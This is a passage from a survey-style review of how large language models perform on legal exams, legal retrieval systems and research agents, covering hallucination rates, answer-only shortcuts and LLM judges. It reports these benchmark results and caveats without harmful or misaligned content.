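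Human experts marked the answers in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026). Claude 3 Opus had the best average, 37.1%, with sample answers and the text of the law in its prompt. OpenAI's o3 averaged 30.5% with the same help, and 17 of its 21 answers got the lowest grade. These are old models, so the results show that the task is hard but don't measure what current systems can do.

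*GPBam* (2026), the most recent test of written answers, had 32 models write full legal opinions on 81 German public law exam cases without looking anything up. Claude Opus 5 scored 76.4 out of 100 and Gemini 3.7 Flash 67.1. The third-best model scored 43.8, and the median was 30.2. A typical model's score is therefore a poor guide to what the best models can do, and a lawyer who tried a weaker system last year may underestimate what is now possible.

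### LegalBench, COLIEE and LEXam

An exam covers one country's curriculum, so researchers also assemble collections of questions from many sources. LegalBench is the usual one for American law. Hu and colleagues count about 91,000 items in it, drawn from 36 collections of legal texts. It includes SARA, and Sadowski and Chudziak took their cases from that version. A model can be good at classifying contract clauses and bad at calculating tax, and an average score across all the tasks doesn't show this difference.

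The COLIEE competition uses the yes/no questions from the Japanese bar exam described in the first section. Its statute task supplies the relevant articles, so it resembles SARA without the arithmetic. Guessing gets about half the answers right, so a score of 70% would be only about 20 points better than guessing.

LEXam (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) has much harder questions. They come from 340 exams that the University of Zurich's law faculty set between 2016 and 2023, covering Swiss, European and international law in German and English. There are 2,841 open questions, each with a professor's reference answer, and 4,696 multiple-choice questions. LLMs mark the answers to the open questions. GPT-5 scored 70.2 out of 100 on these, Gemini 2.5 Pro 67.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 62.8. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 10.

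The multiple-choice questions have an unusual design. Each one lists up to five numbered statements and asks which are correct, and the options are combinations such as "i and iii". The researchers could therefore change the number of options without changing the question. They did this for 385 questions with five statements each:

| Model | 4 options | 8 options | 16 options | 32 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
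| Guessing | 25.0% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o | 53.7% | 36.4% | 22.6% | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.5% | 44.1% | 36.9% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 51.6% | 45.2% | 35.6% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that ordinary multiple-choice tests can make models look too good, because a model can guess or rule out weak options. That is probably right, but the fall to 35.6% doesn't mean that Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong about most of the law. Five statements can be true or false in 2⁵ = 32 ways, so with 32 options every combination is on the list, and the model must judge all five statements correctly. If it judges each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others, then

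p⁵ = 0.356, so p ≈ 0.81

A model that judges four in five statements correctly would get about this score. With four options, one doubtful statement often doesn't matter, because the others rule out the wrong combinations.

Newer models do better. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored about 52% on LEXam's 16-option questions. On the four-option questions, Ovcharov measured 80.8% for GPT-5.6 and 64.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

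### Finding the answer without the question

The wrong options in legal multiple-choice questions often misstate the law regardless of the question. One wrong answer to the question about people under 14 is "perform various everyday transactions". The Civil Code's phrase is "minor everyday transactions", and "various" isn't legal language, so someone who knows the code could reject this option without seeing the question.

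Ovcharov tested this on 11,990 questions from the Ukrainian judges' exam. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only the four options for each question and picked the right one 38.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Ovcharov repeated each question eight times with the options shuffled at random. Haiku got 1,419 questions right all eight times, while guessing would be expected to do so for less than one.

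Removing the questions that one model can guess from the options alone evidently doesn't protect the test against a stronger model. Ovcharov removed such questions, which left 8,128. Given only the options for these, Haiku scored 20.4% and GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%.

A score above 25% can also come from a habit of choosing one position. If a model chooses position j in a share qⱼ of its answers, and the right answer is there in a share gⱼ of the questions, the habit alone earns

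q₁g₁ + q₂g₂ + q₃g₃ + q₄g₄

Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option 92% of the time, and the first option was right in 29% of the questions. This explains nearly all of its score:

| Model | Score from options alone | Expected from habit | Score with the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | 95.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | 42.6% |

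Memorization is another possible explanation, since the exam questions and answers have been public since July 2024. To test for it, Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked models to reproduce its wording, which they could hardly work out from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the wording for 8.6% of the questions tested, so it had probably seen some of them. But when given only the options, it answered those questions no more accurately than the others. Ovcharov didn't run this test on GPT-5.6.

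This shortcut takes some legal knowledge, because the model has to recognize real legal language. But the exam is meant to test a different skill, since lawyers have to answer clients' questions without being given four draft answers, one of them correct. GPT-5.6's score of 95.8% is still impressive, but part of it may come from recognizing which answers are written like real law.

LEXam avoids this problem because options such as "i and iii" contain no law. When GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw only the options for its four-option questions, both scored 22.8%, which is no better than guessing. Their scores when they also see the questions are therefore better evidence of legal ability than scores on exams whose options make sense on their own.

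### Languages and national law

Models generally do better on LEXam's English questions than on its German ones, and better on international law than on Swiss law. The English and German questions come from different exams, so a lower German score could be due to the language, the law or harder questions. To separate these causes, researchers would need to test models on the same questions in both languages, translated carefully enough that the law being tested doesn't change.

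*Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues, 2025) compared small Llama models and two versions of Gemini Flash on legal and general tasks in 15 languages. Answers varied less from run to run in English, but accuracy on some tasks was higher in some other languages. Performance tended to be better in languages whose sentence structure is closer to that of English. The newest of these models was a preview from May 2025, so the gaps may have changed since.

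The answer to a legal question usually depends more on the country than on the language it is asked in. A German speaker in Zurich who asks about notice periods needs Swiss law, but much of the German-language text a model was trained on is probably about Germany. The model could therefore give an answer that is correct only in Germany.

### Questions about particular court decisions

Individual rulings are hard for a model to recall, because it may have seen a ruling only once or not at all. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues asked models specific, checkable questions about randomly chosen US federal cases. The models hallucinated, or stated falsehoods, at rates ranging from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2.

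Those rates come from two 2023 models, so 58% is not an estimate of how often a 2026 model gets a case wrong. High exam scores don't show that the problem has gone away, since exams mostly cover well-known rules, while a lawyer may need an obscure ruling from a district court. When Fan and colleagues read newer models' answers to LEXam's open questions, they still found incorrect and invented authorities among the recurring errors, but they don't give a rate comparable to the earlier ones.

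### Whether stated confidence helps

Wrong answers would do less harm if the model gave them lower confidence than right ones. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, using six open models and medical, financial, mathematical, general and legal questions. The legal questions came from LegalBench.

One measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect signal scores 1, and one no better than chance scores 0.5. The models' stated confidence scored only 0.603. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was about 28 percentage points. A gap of that size would mean, for example, that answers given with 90% confidence were right only 62% of the time. Separate programs trained to predict whether an answer was right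 did a little better, with a best AUROC of 0.672.

These figures are averages over all the subjects, and the largest of the six models had only 33 billion parameters, so they don't show how reliable a leading model's confidence is on legal questions. They are still a good reason not to rely on a model's "I am 95% sure" without first testing the model on similar questions.

Asking a model the same question twice can help filter out wrong answers. Jurayj and colleagues accepted GPT-5's answer to a SARA tax case only if two separate attempts agreed. Across 100 cases, this cut wrong answers from 24 to 9 and right answers from 76 to 73. The other 18 cases would go to a human tax adviser. Of the accepted answers, 89% were right, compared with 76% without the check.

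Comparing a model's repeated answers can't reveal a mistake that it makes every time. When Sadowski and Chudziak ran each of the contradictory tax cases three times, the answers differed in only 11% to 35% of the cases, depending on the model. Most of the models ran at a setting that minimizes random variation, so more varied answers might have exposed more of the contradictions. In this test, asking directly whether the facts were consistent worked much better than asking for the tax again.

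## Answering legal questions from retrieved sources

Lawyers have to cite individual rulings, which models recall poorly. With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search finds relevant rulings and the model can work from their text. Whether the answer is right then depends on the search as well as the model.

### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose the forklift driver worked in Ohio and his lawyer types, "Can a company fire someone for telling his supervisor about bad brakes?" Before the system can answer, its developer has to split every document in the collection into passages. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) used 600-token passages that overlap by 120 tokens, so that a sentence cut off in one passage is usually complete in another.

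The system then looks for passages that match the question. Keyword search scores a passage by how often it contains the question's words, and gives rare words the most weight. The standard scoring formula is BM25. Keyword search can miss the leading Ohio case if the opinion contains terms that aren't in the question, such as "retaliatory discharge" and "defective equipment".

Vector search compares meanings. A model turns the question and every passage into vectors, q and d, and the system calculates

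similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. "Fire" and "discharge" now match, because their vectors are similar. But a Michigan ruling about a worker who complained about brakes would match just as closely as an Ohio one, although Michigan rulings don't bind Ohio courts.

Next, the system ranks the passages and keeps the best, often ten. Some systems add a reranker, a second model that scores each passage by processing it together with the question. A good match in wording doesn't show that a ruling is still good law. An old case that discusses complaints to supervisors at length could rank first even if a higher court has since overruled it.

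Finally, an LLM receives the question and the selected passages and writes an answer with citations. One passage might contain the driver's argument that the law protects reports to a supervisor, while the court's rejection of that argument is in a passage the search didn't select. The model could then cite a real case for the opposite of what the court decided. It can also misread a case even when it receives the whole opinion.

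### The Lexis and Westlaw tools in 2024

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), the first systematic test of the main commercial tools, found all of these errors. The researchers compiled 202 questions: 80 on general legal research, 70 on a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law, 30 on simple facts about cases, and 22 that contained a false premise. They registered the questions publicly before the test so that they couldn't pick ones the tools got wrong. Between March and May 2024, they ran the questions on Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and on two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They marked the answers by hand.

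An answer was incorrect if anything in it was false. A correct answer was grounded if its citations supported its main claims, misgrounded if they didn't, and ungrounded if it had none. For example, the statement that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right, and misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning. Incorrect and misgrounded answers counted as hallucinations, while refusals and ungrounded answers counted as incomplete.

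Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17%. The Westlaw tool answered about 41% accurately and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17%, but it gave incomplete answers to 62%, so nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination. It searches only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, which often didn't cover the question.

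Part of the difference between Lexis and Westlaw may come from length. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and those from Lexis+ AI 219, and a longer answer has more chances to include a mistake. If each claim is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in an answer with n claims is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If each claim independently has a 3% chance of being wrong, an answer with seven claims has about a 19% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with twelve has about a 31% chance. The longer answer is riskier for a lawyer and takes longer to check.

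Magesh and colleagues compared the retrieved documents with the answers to find out what caused the hallucinations. A hallucination could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source didn't apply (wrong court, wrong statute, overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
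| Model misread or misreasoned | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI mostly had trouble finding the right source, while the Westlaw tool often found relevant documents but misread them. Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a definition of moral turpitude, an unrelated term. The Westlaw tool described *Robers v. United States* as holding the opposite of what the Supreme Court decided. In a case about the online game Second Life, it presented the defendant company's announcement as a court ruling.

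Errors that rely on overruled cases can be hard to spot. Lexis+ AI answered a question on abortion law with the "undue burden" standard, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2022. The case it cited, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, is real and no court has overturned it, but it describes the older ruling that the Supreme Court overturned. A lawyer who checked only the status of the cited case would have found nothing wrong. The Westlaw tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without a citation. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it adds citations after writing the text and leaves out any case that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. This would remove citations from the claims that most need checking.

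The vendors had promised much more. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said in February 2024 that RAG reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero". The disagreement is partly about what counts as a hallucination. If only invented cases count, the LexisNexis claim can be true, since its links lead to real documents. But Magesh and colleagues point out that by this definition, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would never hallucinate. Their broader definition also covers real cases that don't support the claim they are cited for. This is more useful to lawyers, who can catch an invented case by looking it up but have to read a real one to see that it doesn't support the claim.

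Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions on purpose, so the 17–33% range doesn't describe everyday use. It doesn't describe the current products either, because the answers from Lexis+ AI were already changing during the study and Thomson Reuters now sells a newer product, CoCounsel Legal. In *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, Tyler Alexander of Thomson Reuters (2026) describes a review in which experienced attorneys assessed CoCounsel Legal on 50 complex tasks. Those tasks come from the company's own benchmark, so the review can't replace an independent retest.

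### Which search methods find more cases

Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026), in *CanLegalRAGBench*, compared 46 combinations of search method, embedding model and passage length on Canadian case law. They had an LLM write questions based on real rulings and kept 532, some in a lawyer's style and some in a layperson's. Law students and a paralegal wrote the reference answers. Recall at 10 is the share of the relevant cases on the reference list found in the first ten results.

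| Search method | Recall at 10 | Recall at 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords (BM25) | 19% | 31% |
| Keywords and vectors, with reranking | 36% | 55% |
| Vectors, with reranking | 41% | 62% |
| Vectors, with repeated drafting | 46% | 63% |

The last method has an LLM draft an answer, searches again with the draft, and does this three times. Drafting helps because a draft answer resembles a court ruling more than a question does. It also helps people who don't know the legal terms. Without reranking or drafting, vector search always ranked the relevant cases better for questions in a lawyer's style than for those in a layperson's, and adding reranking or drafting narrowed the gap.

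The rows use different embedding models, which may explain small differences between the three vector methods. The keyword search also searched whole documents, while the others searched passages. The gap between 19% and 46% is still too large to dismiss.

A recall of 46% understates how useful the results were, because different sets of cases can support a sound answer to the same question. When experts reviewed the results for 30 of the questions, they found relevant cases that weren't on the reference list. But some results were useless. One question came from a person whose ex kept entering the house uninvited, even after the police had come. Two systems returned a ruling about police officers who entered a murder suspect's trailer without permission. Both situations involve entering a home without permission, but in the ruling it was the police who entered, and the legal issue is different.

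When Zhao and colleagues supplied passages from the right cases, 58% to 63% of the claims in the models' answers matched the expert's answer, compared with 42% to 49% when the systems searched for themselves. Some of the remaining mismatches are harmless, because the models wrote long answers with details that the expert had left out.

The retrieved or supplied documents did not support 20% to 29% of the claims. Zhao and colleagues read 50 of the unsupported claims and judged that around half were hallucinations, such as misapplied legal tests, while the rest were reasonable summaries or context. From this they estimate that 8% to 29% of all claims were hallucinations. The upper figure assumes that every unsupported claim was a hallucination, so the true rate is probably well below it.

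### How often answers go beyond their sources

Keyword search did much better on legislation. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems, each combining either BM25 keyword search or E5 vector search with one of four LLMs. The systems answered 149 questions in English about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code. Software split each answer into claims and counted a claim as a hallucination if neither the reference answer nor the retrieved passages supported it.

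The share of answers with at least one such claim ranged from 8.3% to 48.3%. Das and colleagues then had a legal expert write 142 new questions, half on each law, and tested six of the systems on them:

| System | GDPR | Civil code | GDPR, new questions | Civil code, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 45.8% | 42.3% | 40.8% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 30.9% | 15.5% | 18.3% | 9.9% |
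| BM25 + GPT-5 | 20.1% | 8.3% | 22.5% | 33.8% |
| E5 + Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3% | 32.1% | 25.4% | 33.8% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 20.1% | 9.5% | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 36.2% | 22.0% | 18.3% | 25.4% |

On the original questions, GPT-5 worked better with keyword search and GPT-4 with vector search, so no search method was best for every model. Das and colleagues conclude that the new questions confirm their findings. They do confirm that Llama's rates are generally high, but the rate for BM25 with GPT-5, the best system on the civil code, rose from 8.3% to 33.8%, and the GPT-4 systems did best overall. The results in the first two columns were therefore a poor guide to choosing a system.

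Most of the flawed answers contained only one unsupported claim. When GPT-5 answered questions about the GDPR using passages retrieved by BM25, only 1.5% of its claims were hallucinations, but its answers averaged 18 claims each. If errors were independent, about 24% of answers would contain at least one hallucination, close to the 20.1% that Das and colleagues found.

These rates aren't comparable with the 17–33% for the commercial tools, because the definition of a hallucination is narrower. An answer that repeats an irrelevant passage doesn't count as a hallucination here, because the retrieved text supports it, but Magesh and colleagues would have counted it. The definition can matter a lot. In the earlier paper by Das and colleagues, 2.9% of claims were hallucinations when BM25 and GPT-4 were used on the GDPR, but the reference answer supported only 54% of all claims. Many of the other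 claims may be true additions, but nobody checked them all.

The 8.3% figure also looks too low because Das and colleagues report a rate of 16.6% for the same system and questions when they count only contradicted claims. Contradictions should be a subset of all hallucinations, so the two rates evidently come from different comparisons, and at least 16.6% of answers must contain some error.

When asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, many systems explained how to comply, although the GDPR has no such requirement. On the expert's new GDPR questions, all six systems hallucinated more often on false-premise questions than on general research questions. For BM25 with GPT-5, the rates were 30.8% and 15.6%. In 2024, by contrast, Magesh and colleagues had found that the commercial tools were most accurate on false-premise questions, but those false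 premises may have been easier to spot. One question asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels.

The effect of the asker's expertise is less clear than Das and colleagues suggest. They report that questions typical of legal experts generally led to fewer hallucinations than those typical of officials or ordinary citizens, but citizens' questions had a lower hallucination rate than experts' in 12 of 16 comparisons across both laws and all eight systems. On the civil code, for example, the rate with BM25 and Llama was 26% for experts' questions and 80% for citizens', while with BM25 and GPT-5 it was 12% for experts' and 3% for citizens'. Citizens' questions were also simpler, such as asking at what age a child can consent to data processing, so the results don't isolate the effect of how a person phrases a question.

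### Checking claims against the cited case

Finding the remaining errors can take longer than doing the research by hand, in which case the tool saves no time. Experts in the Canadian study took two to three hours to write answers to eight questions, or about 20 minutes each, but needed more than an hour per question to check the documents that the search systems had retrieved. A lawyer checking a single answer would need less time, because the experts were checking results from several systems at once.

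In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested whether LLMs could do this checking. They used 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court and the short explanations that lawyers put in brackets after a citation, such as "(holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense)". An LLM wrote 849 accurate explanations of this kind, then wrote altered versions of them. Of the resulting 3,396 claims, about half contradict the decision and a quarter describe something that isn't in it. Seven models read each claim with the full decision and labeled it supported, refuted or not found.

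The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 97% of the questions correctly, and the weakest, Llama 3.3 70B, answered 81% correctly. Always answering "refuted" would score 50%. Gemini 3 Flash had helped to build the dataset, which may have given it an advantage.

The models were much better at detecting claims that contradicted the decision than claims that were missing from it. On average, they labelled 4.3% of the contradicted claims as supported, compared with 15.4% of the missing ones. The hardest type of claim added a plausible precedent that the court never mentioned. Llama labelled only 24% of these correctly, compared with 95% for Gemini 3 Flash.

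Some models used their own knowledge to fill in information missing from the source. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision identifies the traffic law covering that offense only by number, so the claim is true but isn't stated in the decision. Demir and Canbaz therefore count the answer "supported" as an error. A lawyer might not mind in this case, but a model that relies on its own knowledge this way would also accept a correct rule with a citation to the wrong case.

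Such a checker would be useful for a first pass. Suppose a brief has 100 citations and ten of them make claims that aren't in the cited case. At the average rates, the checker would catch eight or nine of the ten and wrongly flag about two of the others. The lawyer could then start with the ten or so flagged citations instead of all 100, but one or two bad ones would probably go unflagged. Using several models should help, since only eight of the 3,396 claims were misjudged by all seven.

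### A comparison with lawyers

None of these rates shows how lawyers would have done on the same questions. In October 2025, *VLAIR*, a study by the AI testing company Vals AI, compared a group of lawyers with three specialised legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT, which could search the web. They answered 200 questions about US law, which large law firms had helped to write.

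The lawyers came from a US firm and had experience with legal research. They got the questions in the same wording as the tools did and couldn't ask follow-up questions. They could use any database or search tool without generative AI, and had two weeks to submit written answers. They took about 23 minutes per question on average, according to LawNext, a legal technology news site. Other lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

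ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy and the lawyers 71%. The three legal products scored between 78% and 81%, so specialised software made hardly any difference to accuracy. But their citations were better, averaging 76% for quality compared with 70% for ChatGPT.

The lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question. Vals AI attributes this to their understanding of context and to the judgment needed to combine sources or compare the law of several jurisdictions. The lawyers also had the fewest zero scores. Their answers were short and often left out points in the reference answer, so part of the nine-point gap reflects how much they wrote. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) adds that, unlike in a real case, they apparently had no strong incentive to keep researching and no senior partner sending back weak answers.

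Mondaq's *Human vs Machine vs Legal Machine* reports that the lawyers and the AI tools all had trouble determining how many states require hospitals to use a standard application form for financial assistance, which required searching all 50 states' laws. Counsel Stack timed out, and Alexi relied on an incomplete summary. The lawyers and ChatGPT got the substance right but cited only a handful of public sources.

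The three largest vendors are missing from the results. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis didn't take part and gave LawNext no reason. vLex joined but withdrew before publication, saying the test wasn't designed for enterprise AI tools. The study therefore leaves out the products most lawyers use and can't show whether the tools that Magesh and colleagues tested have improved. The rules allowed any vendor to withdraw before publication, which tends to make published scores look better than the market as a whole, though nothing shows that vLex did badly. In *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*, Legal IT Insider expected vendors to object that the three months between testing and publication were too long, but the delay was the same for the companies that stayed in.

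### Agents that search repeatedly

A basic RAG system searches once and answers from what it finds, while an agent chooses its own searches, reads the results and searches again until it has enough to answer. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a newer study from Vals AI, tested 13 models working as agents. Practising attorneys wrote its 413 questions about invented situations under US law. The agents could search the web and a case-law database, open documents, and work for up to three hours per question.

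An answer passed only if it met every criterion on a list, nine on average, and every source it cited checked out. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, passing on 42.9% of the questions. Without tools it passed on 8.7%, so most of its success came from finding and reading the law. Giving partial credit to the answers it wrote with tools raised its score from 42.9% to 85%, which is closer to the 80% in the October 2025 study.

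Across all the models, answers to 29.5% of the questions failed to meet at least one of the most heavily weighted criteria, such as stating the central legal conclusion. Another 4.3% of answers met every criterion but had a bad citation. The agents did worst on questions where authorities conflict or have to be combined, passing 20% of them compared with 30% of other questions. In the earlier study, lawyers had an advantage on that kind of work.

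Agents that used their tools more didn't necessarily give better answers. Kimi K2.6 averaged 112 tool calls per question, and its answers passed on 15.5% of questions. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 29 calls. The stronger agents spent more of their effort reading and verifying the cases they had found, while the weaker ones kept running new searches. All 13 models date from the first half of 2026, so the best current models may well do better.

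Researchers disagree about whether a mostly correct answer is useful. Drozdov and colleagues argue that one missed exception can change the conclusion, so a partly correct answer isn't necessarily partly useful. In *Introducing BigLaw Bench*, Laura Toulme (2026) of the legal AI company Harvey reports that answers became unhelpful only when they met less than 60% of the criteria, because a slightly wrong analysis with the right cases still gives a lawyer a head start. This is convincing for a lawyer who will read those cases, but a tenant asking about an eviction may act on the answer without checking it, so the stricter standard is right for them.

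Scores on Harvey's original benchmark had risen from 60% to 90% since 2024, according to its *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026), so the company needed harder tasks. Its research benchmark consists of US case-law problems that leading models failed even with web search. A low score on these problems would therefore be weak evidence of how a model performs on ordinary research.

The same caution applies to *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which found at least one hallucination in 89% to 99% of agents' attempts at questions on Chinese law. The study kept most of its fixed-answer questions only if six other models had failed them on all four tries. Its breakdown of errors is more useful. It separates mistakes about the law from mistakes in the process, such as misreading a search result or forgetting what the user asked. GPT-5.4 made process mistakes in 46% of attempts with one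 agent framework and 67% with another, but mistakes about the law in about 90% with both. Better software around the model seems to fix process mistakes more easily than mistakes about the law.

The source an agent searches can matter as much as the agent itself. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) presents LegalSearch-R1, an agent with its own database of statutes. It averaged 55.9 points on seven legal tasks, while the best general-purpose research agent scored 39.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, scored 50.6. Nearly all of its lead over DeepSeek came from one task, reciting the text of a statute, where it scored 96.7 and DeepSeek scored 63.3. On the other six tasks, LegalSearch-R1 averaged 49.1 and DeepSeek averaged 48.4.

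## How the right answer is fixed and answers are marked

Every score so far compares a model's output with an answer somebody accepted as correct. For a court case, that answer is usually the court's decision. For a legal question, it may be an official exam key, a professor's model answer or a list of criteria. But higher courts reverse lower ones, and two competent lawyers can give the same essay very different marks. A high or low score may therefore come partly from the answer key or the marking.

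### Decisions that another court might have changed

Suppose a court rejects the forklift driver's claim and he can't afford to appeal. The dataset records a loss, although an appeal might have succeeded. Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, call this label indeterminacy. The recorded outcome, or label, depends on whether someone took a step such as appealing or settling, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. In bail decisions, a well-known example, the data can't show whether a defendant kept in jail would have come back for trial. Leaving such cases out skews the data, because the defendants who get bail aren't a random sample.

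Steging and Zbiegień measured the effect with fair-trial cases from the European Court of Human Rights. A Chamber of seven judges hears most cases first. A few go on to the Grand Chamber, whose 17 judges make the final decision. They treated the Grand Chamber's decisions as correct and the Chamber's as uncertain, since the Grand Chamber might have disagreed. They had 191 Grand Chamber cases and 5,902 Chamber cases, and trained an encoder for long documents on the cases from before 2015.

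They then compared nine ways of handling the Chamber cases in training. One keeps the Chamber's decision as the label, as most earlier studies did. Two leave the Chamber cases out. Another copies the label of the most similar Grand Chamber case. The other five use the judges' individual votes, for example by recording a violation if at least one of the seven judges voted for it, or by keeping only unanimous decisions.

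For one case, the model's average prediction was 0.93, close to a certain violation, when one vote was enough for a violation label, but 0.02 when the model was trained only on unanimous Chamber decisions. The prediction for a second case also differed by 0.91 between two methods. Steging and Zbiegień read both cases and found no clear reason for the differences. The two cases are illustrations, so the prediction for a typical case may differ much less.

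Part of the effect probably arose because the relabelling unbalanced the training sets, which had contained equal numbers of violations and non-violations. Under the one-vote rule, every non-violation with a dissenting judge became a violation, so the model trained on more violations than non-violations and would learn to predict violations more often.

The table shows how well three of the methods did on cases from 2015 onward, measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient. On the scale used here, 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect predictions.

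| Training labels | 34 Grand Chamber cases | 871 Chamber cases |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber decisions unchanged | −4.7 | 14.4 |
| Grand Chamber cases only | 18.7 | 0.1 |
| Grand Chamber cases only, reweighted to resemble Chamber cases | 23.1 | 1.2 |

A model trained on Chamber decisions seems to learn nothing useful about the Grand Chamber, and vice versa. But with 34 test cases, chance could easily move a score by 17 points. Grand Chamber cases are also much longer, and more than half of those in the training set had to be shortened to fit the encoder. The experiment shows that the choice of labels can change predictions a great deal. It can't show which choice is best, and Steging and Zbiegień don't claim it does.

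An applicant who wants to know what a Chamber will decide needs a model trained on Chamber decisions, which bind the parties unless the Grand Chamber changes them. Chamber decisions are correct labels for that purpose, but they become uncertain when someone treats a good score as evidence that a model finds the legally right answer.

### How a language model marks an essay

An essay has to be read and marked because there is no label to compare it with. Lawyers are slow and expensive markers, and LEXam, the Swiss exam collection described earlier, tested 35 models on thousands of open questions. It therefore used LLM judges, which are language models that mark other models' answers.

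The judge receives the exam question, the professor's reference answer and the answer to be marked. It is instructed to explain briefly where the answer differs from the reference, give feedback as a professor would, and choose a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. An answer that gets two of the reference's four sub-points right should score about 0.5. The judge must check that statutes are cited down to the paragraph. It should normally deduct marks for points that aren't in the reference, unless it is certain that they are correct and relevant.

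That last rule makes the marking more consistent, but it gives one professor's view a lot of weight. In a sample question, two Swiss parties and a French one sign a contract that allows arbitration "in Switzerland", and one Swiss party wants to bring a claim against the other. The Swiss statute on international disputes applies only if the French party counts even though it isn't involved in the claim. The reference answer follows the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, which looks only at the parties to the proceedings, and concludes that the statute doesn't apply, while noting that this view is disputed. A student who argued well for the opposite view might lose marks with one examiner and not with another.

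Fan and colleagues have three models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B, mark each answer separately, and they keep the lowest score. This limits the effect of a judge that is too generous, perhaps because it is marking its own answer or one from a related model. In a comparison of four possible judges, GPT-4o was the most generous, while Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro were stricter.

To check the three-model panel, three legally trained experts marked 50 randomly chosen answers from 0 to 10 without seeing each other's marks. The test compares each expert's mark and the panel's mark with the average of the other two experts' marks. For example, if two experts give an answer 5 and 7, their average is 6, so a panel mark of 5 is closer than a third expert's mark of 3. The panel was closer than the first expert on 36 of the 50 answers, the second on 34 and the third on 37.

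Fan and colleagues conclude that the panel can replace a human marker for these questions. The evidence supports this for average scores, but the human standard wasn't very demanding. On average, the experts' marks differed by almost two points out of ten. Their marks had a correlation of 0.70, but only 0.49 on a measure that also counts differences in strictness, so they evidently agreed more about which answers were better than about how many points each deserved. A panel of middling strictness has an advantage in such a test because it will often be closer to the average than an unusually strict or generous expert. The models' marks also differed most from the experts' on answers that the experts disagreed about.

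Random marking errors largely cancel out over thousands of answers, so they have little effect on a ranking of models. They matter far more to a student whose one essay is two points short of a pass. Errors from consistently overgenerous marking don't cancel out, however many answers are marked.

### The Polish appeal chamber exam

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes about public contracts, such as a complaint that a city wrongly rejected a bid. Candidates for the chamber take a multiple-choice test and then have two hours to write a judgment on an invented case. They need at least 50 out of 100 points on the judgment and must not make any fundamental errors.

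In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models take the 2025 exam under the same time limits, with access to a database of statutes, commentary and earlier rulings. The official examining committee marked the judgments the models wrote. Karp and colleagues also gave the judgments to GPT-4o, along with the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

| Written judgment by | Use of legal provisions, out of 30: committee | Same: GPT-4o | Total, out of 100: committee | Same: GPT-4o |
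|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 28 | 37 | 88 |
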